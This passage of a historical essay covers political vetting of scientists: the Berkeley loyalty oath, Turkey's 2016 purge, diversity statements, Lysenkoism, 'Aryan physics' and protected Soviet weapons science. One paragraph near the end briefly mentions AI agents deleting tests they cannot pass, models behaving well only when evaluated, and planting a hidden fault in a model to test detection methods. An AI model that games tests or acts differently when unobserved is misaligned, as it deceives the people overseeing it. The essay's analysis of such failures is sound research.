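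The damage was concentrated in a few departments. Jackson (2008), in *Panofsky Agonistes*, counts six departures from Berkeley's physics department because of the oath, including all four of its theorists. That count is probably one too high. Robert Serber signed the oath and left mainly because of a falling-out between two other physicists, according to a letter Physics Today printed in reply. Wolfgang Panofsky, whom senior colleagues considered the most promising young physicist in the country, also signed, but he resigned after the regents voted to dismiss those who hadn't. Counting only the people who refused to sign would so miss one of the university's most serious losses.

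The oath also put off people who had never worked at the university. The Modern Language Association advised its 6,000 members not to take posts there, as The Harvard Crimson's *Modern Language Group Objects To Tenure Status at California* reported. Edward Teller, Rudolf Carnap and Robert Merton were among those who turned down positions or invitations. Waldinger identified the same mechanism in Germany, but at Berkeley the effect doesn't seem to have lasted. The state supreme court ordered the university to reinstate the non-signers in 1952, and by the mid-1960s a national survey of graduate departments placed Berkeley among the best universities in the country. This is hard to reconcile with the Los Angeles Times column *A reminder* (2017), which describes the resignations as draining the core of Berkeley's scientific faculty.

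The loss to the United States was smaller still. Panofsky moved across the bay to Stanford, where he founded its linear accelerator centre, and work there led to three Nobel prizes. An oath at one university mostly moves scientists to other employers, as long as those employers don't apply the same test. Some employers did apply it. According to Greyber, then a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania, the trustees there overruled the appointment of Gian Carlo Wick, one of the theorists Berkeley fired, because he had refused to sign.

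The oath hardly affected weapons research. The university ran the Los Alamos laboratory, so staff there had to sign it too. A physicist who arrived in June 1950 recalled, in *Berkeley loyalty oath tested politics, fear—not loyalty* (2009), that only two of about 3,000 refused. Laboratory staff may have cared less about tenure than professors did, or may already have been used to security checks.

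### Caution among those who stayed

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, who also turned California down, later ran the largest study of academic fear in this period. In 1955, the study interviewed 2,451 social scientists at 165 American colleges, and he and Wagner Thielens published the results as *The Academic Mind* (1958). Many of the social scientists worried about their reputations or careers, but only 9 percent said they had recently toned down something they had written for fear of controversy. Those at better colleges reported more political attacks on faculty, so the pressure may have been greatest where the best research was done.

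Few social scientists had access to secrets, though defenders of these investigations would say that Soviet spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had worked on the bomb, and that a loyal scholar had nothing to hide. The survey is good evidence that ordinary academics felt the pressure, but much weaker evidence about research, because it relied on people's own accounts and there was no comparable survey from before the investigations.

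The 9 percent is also well below a more recent figure. In 2024 the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, asked university faculty a similar question, and 35 percent said they had toned down their writing. The samples differ, since the later one included faculty in all subjects, but academics evidently censor themselves for many reasons besides official vetting.

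### Turkey after 2016

After a failed coup in July 2016, the Turkish government dismissed academics by emergency decree and published their names in the official gazette. Truthout reported that President Erdoğan said he was targeting followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric in the United States whom he suspected of organising the coup. The government had reason to look for plotters, but that doesn't explain why it also dismissed academics for whom the known link was a declaration they had signed in January 2016, headed "We will not be a party to this crime!" It removed 406 of the signatories by decree, according to *A decade after a declaration* (2026), by the Turkish media and law association MLSA. A review commission rejected 380 of their appeals and announced the rejections only at the end of 2021.

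*The aftereffects of mass dismissals and detentions of academics at Turkish universities* (Hosoglu and Aktürk, 2024) examined all 108 state universities, which had dismissed 3,452 of their 60,385 professors of all ranks, or 5.7 percent. The universities' publications fell from 52,168 in 2016 to 47,940 in 2017, then grew to 57,013 in 2019. Compared with a straight-line extension of the 2012 to 2016 trend, publications were 12 to 14 percent lower in each of the three years after the purge began, about twice the share of professors dismissed.

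The estimated shortfall depends heavily on the trend line. An earlier analysis by Hosoglu and colleagues (2021) used a different baseline and found a shortfall of 7 percent in 2017 and 27 percent in 2018. Chemistry World's *Turkish crackdown takes toll on academic output* (2017) reported a 28 percent drop within about a year of the coup attempt, but the full-year figures don't support that.

Comparing universities gives better evidence than the national trend. Between 2016 and 2017, average publications fell by 6 percent at universities that had dismissed less than 5 percent of their professors, by 10 percent at those that had dismissed 5 to 10 percent, and by 14 percent at those that had dismissed more than 10 percent. This pattern is consistent with the dismissals reducing output, but output at the universities with the most dismissals had already fallen by 7 percent in 2016, while it rose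 at the others. The decrees naming academics began that September and an article takes about six months to appear, so the dismissals can't explain much of that fall.

The purge very likely reduced Turkish research, though by an uncertain amount. Output fell by a larger share than staff numbers did, possibly because fear made the remaining academics less productive. Other possible causes are detentions and the loss of lecturers and research assistants, whom the 5.7 percent figure excludes. One scholar quoted in Times Higher Education's *Turkey crackdown ‘will have knock-on effect’ for research quality* (2019) thought that fear was also discouraging creative and critical work, an effect that a count of papers would not show.

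### Diversity statements

Some American universities have asked job applicants to describe in a statement how they have advanced diversity, equity and inclusion and how they would in future. James Paul and Robert Maranto found this requirement in 19 percent of the academic job advertisements they sampled for *Other Than Merit* (2021). Whether it counts as political value vetting depends on how committees score the answers. An applicant who has helped struggling students through a physics course has shown a skill relevant to teaching, which is part of a professor's job, and defenders say the statements reward this kind of record.

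A scoring guide that Berkeley used for diversity statements gave low marks to applicants who said they would treat all students the same, a position many people hold on principle. In a 2019 essay for the American Mathematical Society, Abigail Thompson, then head of mathematics at the University of California, Davis, compared the requirement to submit such statements to the university's 1950 loyalty oath. The comparison is fair where committees grade opinions, although an applicant who fails loses one job opportunity rather than a career. The same objection applies to the Trump administration's 2025 plan to ask applicants for federal jobs how they would advance the president's policies.

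In a life sciences search in 2018–19, Berkeley scored diversity statements first and cut 893 qualified applicants to 214. If the scores were unrelated to research ability, and the committee could recognise ability perfectly, this would lower the expected ability of the best remaining candidate by about 0.44 standard deviations. The real loss could be smaller, and the screening could even lead to hiring a better researcher if good mentors also tend to be good researchers. No study seems to compare the later research of departments that used the statements with that of departments that didn't. Several universities have since dropped the statements, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2024 and the University of California in 2025.

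### Comparing the cases

| Case | Penalty | Share affected | Evidence on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933–34 | Dismissal, often exile | 13 to 18% of scientists in three fields, mostly for descent | Strong on the loss of people, none on nationwide conformity |
| Soviet Academy, 1929 | Dismissal, some arrests | 11% of full-time staff, few of them senior scientists | No usable estimate |
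| California, 1949–51 | Dismissal, reversed in 1952 | 31 faculty fired, dozens more resigned | Memoirs and department histories |
| US social scientists, 1955 | Investigation, sometimes dismissal | 9% toned down their writing | Large survey, but only self-reports |
| Turkey, 2016–18 | Dismissal, some detentions | 5.7% of professors | Moderate, sensitive to the assumed trend |
| Diversity statements | Rejection for a post | 76% of qualified applicants in one search | No usable estimate |

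The best evidence comes from the case where politics played a small part, and there are hardly any measurements of research from the most purely political cases. Still, it is fairly secure to conclude that a state that drives out its best scientists can lose research output for decades, whatever its reason. The loss is much smaller when the scientists can move to another employer in the same country, as most of the Californians did. If a national government vets every university and laboratory, the scientists it rejects have to emigrate or leave science.

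Conformity is harder to measure, but recent American evidence gives some idea of what to look for. *Science under Threat?* (2026) compares American and British economists before and after the political changes of 2025. American economists' output of papers on gender, race and the environment fell by an estimated 0.23 per author per year relative to Britain, compared with 0.03 for all other papers, though the difference between the two estimates is imprecise. Output did not fall more at universities that relied heavily on federal money. If that pattern holds elsewhere, scientists under political pressure may keep publishing at nearly the same rate but avoid certain questions.

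## What happened when states prescribed scientific conclusions?

In 1948 the Soviet government made the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko compulsory and banned genetics, which fully returned to Soviet universities only after 1964. This left biologists with less freedom than scientists who can avoid a sensitive topic and still report honestly on everything else. A group of Nazi physicists wanted their government to impose similar restrictions on relativity and quantum theory, but never won lasting support.

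### A quick answer to a farm crisis

Lysenko came from a Ukrainian peasant family and began his research at a remote experimental station in Azerbaijan, where he studied how temperature affects crops. An early visitor judged him talented but uneducated and extremely egotistical, according to Times Higher Education's *Why dogma into science won't go*. Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn because it needs a cold spell before it will form grain, but a hard frost can kill it. Lysenko proposed chilling the seeds and sowing them in spring, a technique known as vernalisation. The effect on the plant is real, but botanists had studied it since the nineteenth century without finding that it increased yields, as Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019) recount in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*.

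Lysenko then claimed that vernalisation also changed a plant's heredity, so that winter wheat could become spring wheat and pass the change on. With the philosopher Isaak Prezent he built this into a general doctrine called Michurinist biology, after the plant breeder Ivan Michurin. They denied that genes exist and held that organisms inherit characteristics their parents acquired. If that were true, breeders could train a crop directly instead of crossing plants and selecting among the offspring for several generations. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to produce a new variety, while Lysenko promised one in two or three.

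The Soviet government badly wanted fast results. It had forced peasants into collective farms and seized their grain, and in 1932–33, after droughts and crop failures, about six million people died of famine. In 1929, four respected specialists had called vernalisation promising but advised thorough testing before farms adopted it widely. The authorities ordered its immediate use in 1931.

Lysenko's early support was not purely political. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant scientist, also helped him. Vavilov had collected seeds in about 50 countries and was the first president of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences. According to deJong-Lambert and Krementsov (2017), in *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*, Vavilov praised vernalisation at an international congress in 1932 because it might let him cross varieties from distant regions by making them flower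 when he wanted.

By 1935 it was clear that vernalisation took an unrealistic amount of labour and could do harm because fewer of the treated seeds germinated, but Lysenko blamed enemies for these problems.

### From Vavilov's arrest to the 1948 session

The government removed Vavilov as president of the agricultural academy in 1935 and appointed Lysenko in 1938. Between 1936 and 1938 it shot 12 of the academy's 52 members. In 1939 Lysenko and Prezent complained to the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov was making anti-Soviet statements and that he and other geneticists were trying to make it look as if the country persecuted science. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in 1943.

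Borinskaya and colleagues count at least ten leading researchers at his plant-breeding institute who were shot by the state or died in prison, 12 who survived years of prison or exile, and more than 26 who lost their jobs after his arrest. They call this list far from complete and give no total for the country's geneticists because no exact figure is available. The purge of 1936–38 killed people in every profession, so it would be wrong to attribute all of these deaths to the dispute about heredity.

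Joravsky writes in *The Lysenko Affair* that Lysenko dominated Soviet genetics for about thirty years, until 1965. But Lysenko had serious rivals for the first part of that time. Universities taught genetics until 1948, and after the war its supporters tried to regain influence. Anton Zhebrak, a geneticist who had also worked in the party's propaganda department, asked British and American colleagues to criticise Lysenko in print. This worked well while the wartime alliance lasted, but when the Cold War began in 1947, these foreign contacts made the geneticists look disloyal.

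Another famine, which killed about two million people, had meanwhile given Lysenko a new opportunity. In late 1946 Stalin gave him 200 grams of seed from a branched variety of wheat. Lysenko promised that it would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800. He knew that earlier attempts to introduce the branched variety had failed. In October 1947 he wrote to Stalin asking for administrative measures against geneticists. Stalin replied that Michurin's approach was the only scientific one.

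This exchange was private, and some officials still thought the question was open. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, the young head of the party's science section and the son of a Politburo member, gave a lecture criticising Lysenko for suppressing other approaches. Lysenko listened in secret, complained to Stalin and offered to resign from the academy. Zhdanov had to write a letter of repentance. The Politburo let Lysenko present a report on the state of biology, and Stalin edited it (Kojevnikov 1998, *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work*).

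Lysenko gave his report to a session of the agricultural academy that opened on 31 July 1948 before about 700 people. His allies had prepared the session so quickly that most of his opponents outside the academy didn't know about it, and the geneticist Joseph Rapoport struggled to get into the building. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. In his closing remarks, published as *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee "has examined my report and approved it", which meant that anyone who kept arguing would be opposing the party. Three of the eight recanted at once and four later. Rapoport refused, and the party expelled him.

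### The ban and its slow end

Within three weeks, the higher education minister ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought Michurinism. The universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors, according to Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics. He also gave a much looser figure of several thousand people who lost their jobs, their rank or a leading post. Officials destroyed textbooks and stocks of mutant strains.

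The party let the Academy of Sciences, the country's main research body, purge itself. The Academy's presidium issued a decree, *Michurinist Biology* (1948), that removed two senior biologists from their posts and closed a genetics laboratory, but the Academy lost fewer staff than the universities did. Its president, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's brother, endorsed Lysenko in public but wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful".

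The ban had gaps. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov, had bred a rust-resistant wheat by genetic methods, but he told the 1948 session that his work rested on Michurinist biology. He kept breeding high-yielding wheat while Lysenko was in power, which deJong-Lambert and Krementsov take as evidence that the campaign was less comprehensive than historians used to think.

Lysenko's position began to weaken while Stalin was still alive. Pollock (2009) reports in *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again* that Central Committee officials criticised him harshly in those years. In 1952 a botanical journal attacked his views on species. Stalin reportedly said Lysenko should be forced to love criticism, a remark Borinskaya and colleagues take from the historian Valery Soyfer. But Nikita Khrushchev, who came to power after Stalin's death, believed Lysenko's new promises of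 bigger harvests. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter demanding an end to his domination of biology. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser.

Physics institutes began to shelter genetics laboratories in 1956–57, and genetics returned to the curriculum after the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964. Many of the people who had risen with Lysenko kept their posts. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, led the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978, and Michurinists went on training students in agricultural colleges. Borinskaya and colleagues argue that Russian biology still suffers because several generations learned from such teachers. No study seems to have measured this loss as Waldinger measured Germany's, but in both countries the purge led to poor appointments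 that outlasted it.

### How the error survived bad harvests

A failed harvest is weak evidence against a farming method, because harvests also depend on the weather. Suppose a farm's yield varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 20 percent, and vernalisation changes it by 10 percent. If the farm only compares its average yields before and after adopting the method, it needs 32 years of harvests from each period before the expected difference reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. Comparing neighbouring plots, one treated and one untreated, is much faster. If chance differences within each pair also have a standard deviation of 20 percent, 16 pairs are enough, and an experimental station can sow them all in one spring.

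The feedback was slow largely because the state put vernalisation straight into use on farms. Lysenko rejected statistics, and Borinskaya and colleagues write that standard tests did not confirm the benefits he claimed. Whenever a method failed, he promised bigger yields from another one, and it would again take several seasons for the failure to show.

Scientists with contrary results also had fewer and fewer places to take them. The dates in this table come from deJong-Lambert and Krementsov and from Borinskaya and colleagues.

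| What Lysenko or his allies controlled | From |
|---|---|
| His own journal, the *Bulletin of Vernalization* | 1932 |
| The plant-breeding institute in Odessa | 1936 |
| Some of the content of biology textbooks | 1937–39 |
| The Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences | 1938 |
| Vavilov's two institutes and the Institute of Experimental Biology | 1940 |
| University departments of genetics and Darwinism | 1948 |

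Lysenko's critics also had to answer political charges. At a public debate in December 1936, leading geneticists gave a detailed critique of his experiments, and his side called genetics foreign, bourgeois and fascist. By the next debate, in October 1939, the Soviet Union had signed its pact with Nazi Germany. Lysenko's side dropped the word "fascist", and geneticists had to play down the antifascism of their British and American colleagues, though nothing had changed in genetics to justify either adjustment.

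At the 1948 session, Lysenko's side accused geneticists of disobedience. One of his supporters said that free discussion had ended with the 1939 debate and that geneticists had engaged in factionalism ever since. Party members were supposed to stop arguing once they lost an internal debate. Kojevnikov explains that by applying this rule to biology, Lysenko's side recast the geneticists from partners in a dispute as disloyal saboteurs whom the state had to suppress. An official who heard that one of Lysenko's methods had failed could now treat the report as evidence about the person who made it, much as the official in Morris's model treats a warning. Even Yuri Zhdanov, who had a party post and a powerful father, had to apologise for criticising Lysenko.

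### What historians dispute

The Soviet famine of 1932–33 mostly preceded Lysenko's influence, though popular accounts sometimes blame him for the Soviet famines. Collectivisation, grain seizures and drought had already damaged farming, and the crisis helped him to rise. His later effect on agriculture is harder to judge. According to a review by Robert Young, wheat yield statistics in *The Problem of Lysenkoism* (Lewontin and Levins, 1976) suggest that Lysenko did not do much harm. But Young also reports an estimate that cluster planting, one of Lysenko's schemes, wasted a billion roubles. Lysenko denied that plants of the same species compete with one another, so he saw no harm in crowding them together.

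National yields can't show how much Lysenko's doctrines reduced harvests, because better machinery or more fertiliser could have hidden a loss, and some of the good wheat of the period came from breeders such as Luk'ianenko, who only pretended to follow him. The direct damage to harvests was probably much smaller than the damage from collectivisation. The absence of varieties that dismissed geneticists would have bred may have been a greater loss, but it can't be measured.

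Historians also disagree about how far scientists used ideology for their own ends. In an earlier book, Krementsov described the campaign as the party's attempt to take complete control of the scientific community. Kojevnikov objects that this generalises from biology alone. In his account, politicians called for criticism and debate in the sciences but rarely cared about the result. Rival groups of scholars put their quarrels over theories and institutes into political language and asked party leaders to settle them. Geneticists did this too. Zhebrak lobbied the Central Committee for a new genetics institute with himself as director.

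Kojevnikov's best evidence comes from linguistics. The field's official doctrine came from Nikolai Marr, who had linked the development of languages to stages in the development of society. After 1948, Marr's followers copied Lysenko's session, down to the titles of the speeches, and suppressed their opponents one institute at a time. In April 1950, Georgian party leaders introduced Stalin to Arnold Chikobava, one of the few linguists still openly opposed to Marr. About ten weeks later, Stalin attacked the doctrine in *Pravda*, declaring that "no science can develop and flourish without a battle of opinions". Soviet linguists went back to the approach their foreign colleagues used.

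Borinskaya and colleagues see less room for chance in biology. They write that Lysenko was guaranteed to win and call him only Stalin's minion. The letters of October 1947 support them about the final round, since they show that Stalin had taken Lysenko's side months before Zhdanov's lecture. But Kojevnikov seems right that ideology did not determine the outcome, because Stalin suppressed the international mainstream in one field and restored it in another.

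The historian Nils Roll-Hansen puts less weight on Stalin's despotism. He argues that ideological and economic pressure for practical results led Soviet biology into wishful thinking, according to *The Lysenko Effect by Nils Roll-Hansen*, a summary on the economists' mailing list OPE-L. This explanation fits the early 1930s, when Vavilov and other good scientists hoped vernalisation would prove useful. It fits 1948 less well, because by then leaders of several biological disciplines had openly criticised Lysenko and the party had to silence them.

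### "Aryan physics"

Scientists with better credentials began the campaign in Germany. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and both had supported Hitler since 1924. They rejected relativity and much of quantum theory as overly abstract and mathematical "Jewish physics", and wanted a "German" or "Aryan" physics closer to experiment. After 1933 Stark took charge of the national physics institute and the main research funding body.

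Their main success was keeping Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, out of a chair in Munich. Arnold Sommerfeld, who held the chair, wanted Heisenberg to succeed him. In July 1937 the SS newspaper, with Stark's support, attacked Heisenberg as a "white Jew". Heisenberg appealed to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who had him investigated for a year and then cleared him. Himmler advised him to separate scientific results from the scientists behind them when he lectured, which in practice meant teaching relativity without praising Einstein. In 1939 the chair still went to Wilhelm Müller, who had worked in mechanics and was not a theoretical physicist.

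The movement got little further. Stark made enemies in the government and lost control of research funding in 1936. In November 1940 the two sides met in Munich and produced a statement accepting the experimental findings behind special relativity and calling quantum mechanics the only known way to calculate atomic processes. In 1942 Carl Ramsauer, an industrial physicist who headed the German Physical Society, warned the education minister that German physics was falling behind American physics, partly because of the attacks on theory. Heisenberg received a leading post in Berlin that year. These changes did not bring back the physicists who had left after the dismissals of 1933.

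### Why the outcomes differed

The clearest difference is that Lysenko had a patron who could end the argument. Stalin edited Lysenko's report, and the party then enforced it everywhere. Lenard and Stark had friends in the Nazi party, but Hitler never ruled on relativity, and the SS, the education ministry and the armed forces each had their own interests. Lysenko also promised to produce food quickly, which Stalin wanted, whereas "Aryan physics" offered no weapon, machine or method of calculation to replace what it rejected.

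Appointments also mattered. By 1940, Lysenko and his allies ran nearly all the main centres of genetics and plant breeding, while Stark's group won only a few professorships and never controlled the physicists' professional society.

Physics also gave faster and clearer feedback. Quantum mechanics predicts the wavelengths of light that an atom emits, and a laboratory can check these predictions in days. Few Nazi officials could judge such a result themselves, but industrial and military researchers who needed the theory and still had their jobs could tell them about it. In the Soviet Union, feedback alone did not stop Lysenko, who kept rising even though vernalisation had visibly disappointed by 1935. Marr's followers in linguistics fell from favour within weeks once Stalin changed his mind, although no experiment had discredited them. These few cases suggest that the patron mattered most,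 and that clear feedback helped mainly by affecting what a patron could be persuaded to believe.

AI research would probably resemble physics on the question of what models can do. If a government insisted that a politically favoured training method produced better models, a laboratory could test the claim in an afternoon by running the resulting model and a rival one on the same programming problems. Developers can inflate a benchmark score by training for the test, but users soon notice when a model can't write working code.

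Alignment is closer to farming, because the failures that matter may be rare or may first appear after years of use. A developer can quickly count how often an agent deletes the tests it can't pass, but it takes much longer to learn whether a model that behaves well in evaluations will also behave well with more freedom or when nobody is checking its work. A state could therefore have very capable models and a mistaken official theory of why they are safe. Better experiments could shorten the wait, as paired plots would have done for vernalisation. For example, one team could train a hidden fault into a model and see whether another team finds it using the officially approved method. The second team would have to be free to report that the method had missed the fault.

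A political leader's ability to impose such a theory would vary by country. Companies do most of the leading AI work, so even a determined ruler would probably control fewer scientific appointments than Stalin did. But a government chooses the heads of its own testing bodies, and it would rely on them to tell it that its theory was wrong.

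## How did states that vetted scientists still build bombs, rockets and computers?

The Soviet government tested its first atomic bomb a year after it banned genetics, and in 1957 it launched the first artificial satellite. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and launched a satellite in 1970, while Red Guards, the young militants of Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution, were attacking its scientists as class enemies. These achievements are the best evidence that political vetting and technical strength can coexist. In both countries, officials shielded the weapons work from at least part of the vetting. How well that worked depended on who did the shielding and how much of the necessary talent the country already had.

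### The conference that never met

Soviet philosophers had long attacked relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealist" because the theories seemed to make the physical world depend on the mind, which official Marxism denied. After Lysenko's victory over the geneticists in August 1948, physicists at Moscow University saw a chance to use this charge against the Academy of Sciences, whose members they accused of monopolising journals and money. The two groups had been fighting over posts for years. In 1944 the university's physicists had passed over Igor Tamm, a future Nobel laureate, for the chair of theoretical physics he had held before the war.

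Kojevnikov's *President of Stalin's Academy* (1996) uses archival records to reconstruct what followed. In November 1948 the minister of higher education and Sergei Vavilov, the Academy's president, drafted a letter asking the party to allow a national conference on the lack of criticism of idealism in physics. Vavilov added a phrase that gave the Academy a role in the conference. Lysenko had won partly by settling the outcome before the Academy could react, and Vavilov presumably wanted to prevent that from happening again.

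The organising committee met for three months, and the university's side spoke at least three times as often as its opponents. By mid-March 1949 the committee had approved almost all the speeches, reserved a hall and drafted a resolution. The resolution accused Lev Landau and Abram Ioffe, two of the country's leading physicists, of grovelling to the West, and others of "cosmopolitanism" or spreading idealism. Most of the main targets were Jewish, and the newspapers were running an antisemitic campaign against "cosmopolitans" at the time, so this was ethnic persecution as well as political vetting. Nobody on the committee called quantum mechanics itself idealist. Kojevnikov concludes that the conference would have changed who ran Soviet physics without banning any theory.

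The conference was due to open on 21 March but never did. The usual explanation is that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the bomb project, told his political supervisor Lavrenty Beria that the bomb depended on relativity and quantum mechanics, and Stalin called the conference off. The historian David Holloway accepts this story in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history of the project. The American Spectator's review of the book, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995), repeats Stalin's supposed instruction to Beria, "Leave them in peace". In the best-known version, Stalin added that they could always shoot the physicists later.

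Kojevnikov found no document to support any of this, and the details vary between accounts. In one version Beria asks Kurchatov about purging physics, and in another Kurchatov warns Stalin directly. The surviving papers show that on 2 April the minister proposed 10 May as a new date for the conference, this time without Vavilov's signature. A week later the party's head of propaganda, Dmitry Shepilov, advised the Central Committee's Secretariat to postpone it because of poor preparation, without naming a new date. The Secretariat agreed, apparently without much discussion, and by October an official had filed the matter as cancelled. Kojevnikov suspects a quiet intrigue, probably involving Vavilov. He also doubts that Kurchatov had enough influence to intervene before he had produced a working bomb.

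That last argument seems weak. Holloway (1996) dates the first test to August 1949, which was only five months away, so an interruption that spring would have been unusually damaging. A private conversation may also leave no written record. Still, the anecdote rests on recollection, so it is not reliable evidence of Stalin's exact words.

The general claim that the bomb protected physics is better supported. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (Vizgin, 1999) argues that physicists used the weapons project to protect themselves throughout the 1940s and 1950s and so escaped the fate of the geneticists. This is compatible with most of what Kojevnikov found, because his doubts concern one decision, while Vizgin's claim covers two decades of disputes. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the Allied bomb, reviewed Holloway's book in The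 New York Review of Books and suggested that physics was also spared because some Soviet physicists were brave and because the field had no charlatan like Lysenko. The second reason fits the committee's records well, since the university physicists wanted posts and funds and had no rival physics with which to promise Stalin faster results.

### How far the exemption went

Vavilov defended physics with a distinction he took from Lenin. Experts would decide the technical questions, while philosophers and politicians would help interpret the answers. A physicist could therefore calculate with quantum mechanics as long as he described it in acceptable terms. This protection was weaker where no weapon depended on the theory. Relativistic cosmology, for instance, could be rejected outright because it allowed for a finite universe. Pechenkin judges that the ideological campaigns did no great damage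 to research in physics and chemistry, but that they encouraged conformism and narrowed what scientists were willing to explore.

The state still imprisoned and spied on scientists it exempted. The police had held Landau for a year in 1938–39, until the physicist Peter Kapitza got him out. Landau's group later did calculations for the bomb, but the draft resolution of 1949 named him anyway. A secret police report of December 1957, published as the Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017), draws on agents who had reported his private remarks about party leaders. The rocket engineer Sergei Korolev fared worse. The police arrested him in 1938, sent him to a gold mine in the far east, then made him work in a prison design bureau until 1944. He nearly died in custody. In 1957 he led the team that launched the first satellite.

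Three other things helped the Soviet bomb along, and each makes it weaker evidence that vetting does no harm:

- **Money.** In March 1946 the government raised research spending and scientists' salaries and privileges.
- **Espionage.** Soviet agents obtained the British report that had judged a bomb feasible. Hargittai writes that the project's leaders gave scientists tasks without telling them where the information came from, which left them little room for their own ideas. They had less intelligence to work from on the hydrogen bomb and had to invent more, so that weapon says more about the strength of Soviet physics.
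- **People trained earlier.** The project's key scientists came from Ioffe's institute in Leningrad, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Ioffe had founded it in 1918, and it grew up in a decade when the government still tolerated specialists who were not Communists.

Before the discovery of nuclear fission at the end of 1938, Soviet officials had no military reason to protect nuclear physics, and critics complained that modern theory was out of touch with practice. Vizgin credits the physicists who defended their subject then with making the later bomb project possible. If the government had spared only the research it could already see a use for, it would have had far fewer nuclear physicists to call on when it decided in 1942 that it wanted a bomb.

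The scientists' position improved once the bomb worked. *Dialogues about knowledge and power in totalitarian political culture* (Kojevnikov, 1999) describes a series of compromises between Soviet politicians and scientists, and by about 1960 the terms had shifted in the scientists' favour. The leaders of the nuclear and space programmes who signed the 1955 letter against Lysenko used this new standing to help genetics, which had no such protection.

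### Denouncing cybernetics while building computers

A state can condemn a science while using its machines, as the Soviet Union did with cybernetics and computers. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the term "cybernetics" in 1948 for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Soviet newspapers and journals attacked it from 1950, and a 1954 philosophical dictionary called it a "reactionary pseudoscience". Its critics objected to comparing human thought to a machine, and objected even more to explaining society with engineering ideas, because they considered society a subject for Marxists.

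In *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002), Slava Gerovitch finds no master plan behind the Soviet campaign against cybernetics. Journalists and philosophers knew they were supposed to criticise American ideas, and cybernetics was an easy target that most of them knew very little about.

The Soviet government was meanwhile building computers as fast as it could. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev had a small electronic computer in regular use by the end of 1951. By 1953 Lebedev had completed a much faster machine in Moscow, and a separate design bureau had produced the Strela, which did calculations for nuclear weapons. Engineers protected themselves by choosing their words carefully. The editor of the 1953 Russian translation of Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory replaced the word "information" with "data" throughout. Andrews mentions cybernetics as a science that political dogma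 affected less than others, but that is accurate only for computer building, not for the theory.

People with military connections rehabilitated cybernetics. In 1955 Sergei Sobolev, Anatoly Kitov and Aleksei Lyapunov, who all knew the new computers from defence work, defended it in the country's main philosophy journal. The Academy created a council on cybernetics in 1959, and in 1961 the party promised in its new programme to use cybernetics widely in building communism. Geneticists and linguists then protected their own work by calling it cybernetics. Gerovitch argues that reformers first valued cybernetics as a precise language, free of ideology, but that it became another official jargon once everyone had to use it.

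The timing of the Soviet campaign against cybernetics doesn't fit well with the popular view that it caused the country's later weakness in computing. The attacks lasted about five years, and when they ended, Soviet machines were among the best in Europe. Soviet computing fell seriously behind in the 1960s and 1970s, when cybernetics was in favour. The campaign may have put some students off the subject and delayed civilian uses of computers, though probably by a few years at most.

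Planning and industry explain more of the Soviet lag in computing than political vetting does. Soviet factories made unreliable components, and different ministries ordered machines that could not run one another's programs. A factory manager who had to meet a monthly output target had little reason to stop production to install a computer, particularly one that might give the planners a more accurate picture of his stocks. Western export controls added to these problems. At the end of 1967, partly because Soviet computing was already behind, the government chose to base its main family of computers on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. This gave Soviet users access to a large body of existing software, but it also contributed to the lag, because the new machines were designed to match a product already on sale.

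Politics still did some damage after 1955, though of a different kind. In 1959 Kitov wrote to Khrushchev proposing a national computer network that the army and the civilian economy would share, and criticised the defence ministry for its slow use of computers. He lost his post and his party membership because he had embarrassed his superiors, not because of his views on Marxism. That could end a career in many organisations, but in the Soviet Union he had no rival employer to take the idea to.

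### China's patchy protection

The Cultural Revolution began in 1966, and Red Guards soon took over scientific institutes and stopped nearly all research. Most universities admitted no students until about 1971. In the early years, new scientists got real training only in the nuclear and military space projects, Gordin and colleagues report. Prime Minister Zhou Enlai tried to keep these projects running and protect their leaders.

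Zhou Enlai did not always succeed in protecting scientists. In June 1968 a mob beat to death Yao Tongbin, a leading specialist in missile materials. After that, Zhou reportedly ordered a list of key experts for soldiers to guard. In October Zhao Jiuzhang, one of the main advocates of a Chinese satellite, took his own life after months of persecution. China put the satellite into orbit eighteen months later. In 1999 the Chinese government honoured 23 founders of the bomb, missile and satellite programmes, including Yao and Zhao.

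Agreeing with the leader did not guarantee scientists' safety either. In August 1964 Mao told a group of philosophers that matter is infinitely divisible. His remark encouraged physicists in Beijing to develop a theory in which protons and neutrons consist of smaller particles, which they called stratons. The theory was respectable physics, close to the quark model being developed in the West, and many of its creators had helped to build the hydrogen bomb. Radicals still attacked some of them after 1966 and kept them from presenting the theory at an international meeting in Beijing. Gordin and colleagues take this as a sign that the "nuclear umbrella" protected physicists less under Mao than under Stalin. A likely reason is that the Soviet party could cancel a purge of physics with one decision, whereas Red Guards acted on their own initiative in hundreds of places.

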